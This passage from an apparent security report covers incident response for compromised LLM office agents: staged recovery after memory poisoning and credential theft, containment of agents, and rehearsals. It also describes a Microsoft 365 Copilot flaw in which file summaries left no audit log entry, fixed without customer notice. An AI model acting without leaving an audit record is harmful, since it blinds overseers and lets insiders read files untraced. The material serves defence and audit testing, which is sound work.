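Switching to another model doesn't end the incident, because the poisoned memory, stolen passwords and forwarding rule remain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends restoring network and messaging access in stages, after the team has replaced the credentials, checked the access rules and run a test with canaries. It also advises keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, where ordinary agents can't alter it.

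Some alarms justify restricting the assistant but not shutting it down. *Beyond Zero* describes containments, which remove some or all of an agent's or user's access when a pattern looks risky. The user can lift some containments by passing an extra check, while others stay in place until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the user and their manager. For example, the office assistant could lose the ability to send messages but still summarise mail while an analyst investigates a doubtful alarm.

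*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives a similar order of response and recommends regular rehearsals. The office assistant's team could plant a test email in the fictional employee's mailbox without warning the analysts, then time how long they take to notice it, cut off access and correctly list what data left. Rehearsals are useful partly because few people have tested these procedures. The important research directions listed in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) include cleaning up poisoned memory, replacing credentials, reconstructing what happened and notifying downstream parties.

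### Flaws that vendors fix without an advisory

A company can follow every public advisory and still not know that its assistant had a flaw. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that this happened when the summary did not include a link to the file. A dishonest employee could have used the flaw to read files without leaving a record, but it also happened by accident. Zenity's chief technology officer had reported the same problem a year earlier.

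Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August and told the researcher that it did not plan to inform customers. It said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, because customers had nothing to install after it updated its own servers, and because it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records that organisations were left unaware of gaps in their logs.

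Microsoft's position has some logic, because advisories exist largely to tell customers what to update. But customers of a hosted product may need to act even when they have nothing to update. An organisation that investigated a leak in the summer of 2025 might have cleared someone because the log showed no access, and it would need to know that the log was unreliable. Pistachio makes a similar point about companies that are legally required to keep access records.

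Vendors sometimes publish a CVE even when customers have nothing to install, as happened with EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated critical. Microsoft also published *CVE-2026-42824* for another Copilot flaw it had already fixed, and wrote that the entry was meant "to provide further transparency". Weaknesses in a model are harder to record as CVEs, because retraining the model to resist a new kind of malicious email lowers the attack's success rate, and there may be no faulty version to list.

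The company using the office assistant should therefore ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to report any flaw that exposed the company's data or left gaps in its logs, even if there is no patch to install. It should also follow the researchers who study the product, since they often publish flaws that the vendor doesn't.

The company can test whether the log is complete. A tester, acting as the fictional employee, asks the assistant to summarise, quote, compare and translate a test file, with and without a link to it, and checks that every request produced an entry. Comparing the assistant's log with the file store's own record would also reveal some gaps in real use. The team should repeat the test after every update.
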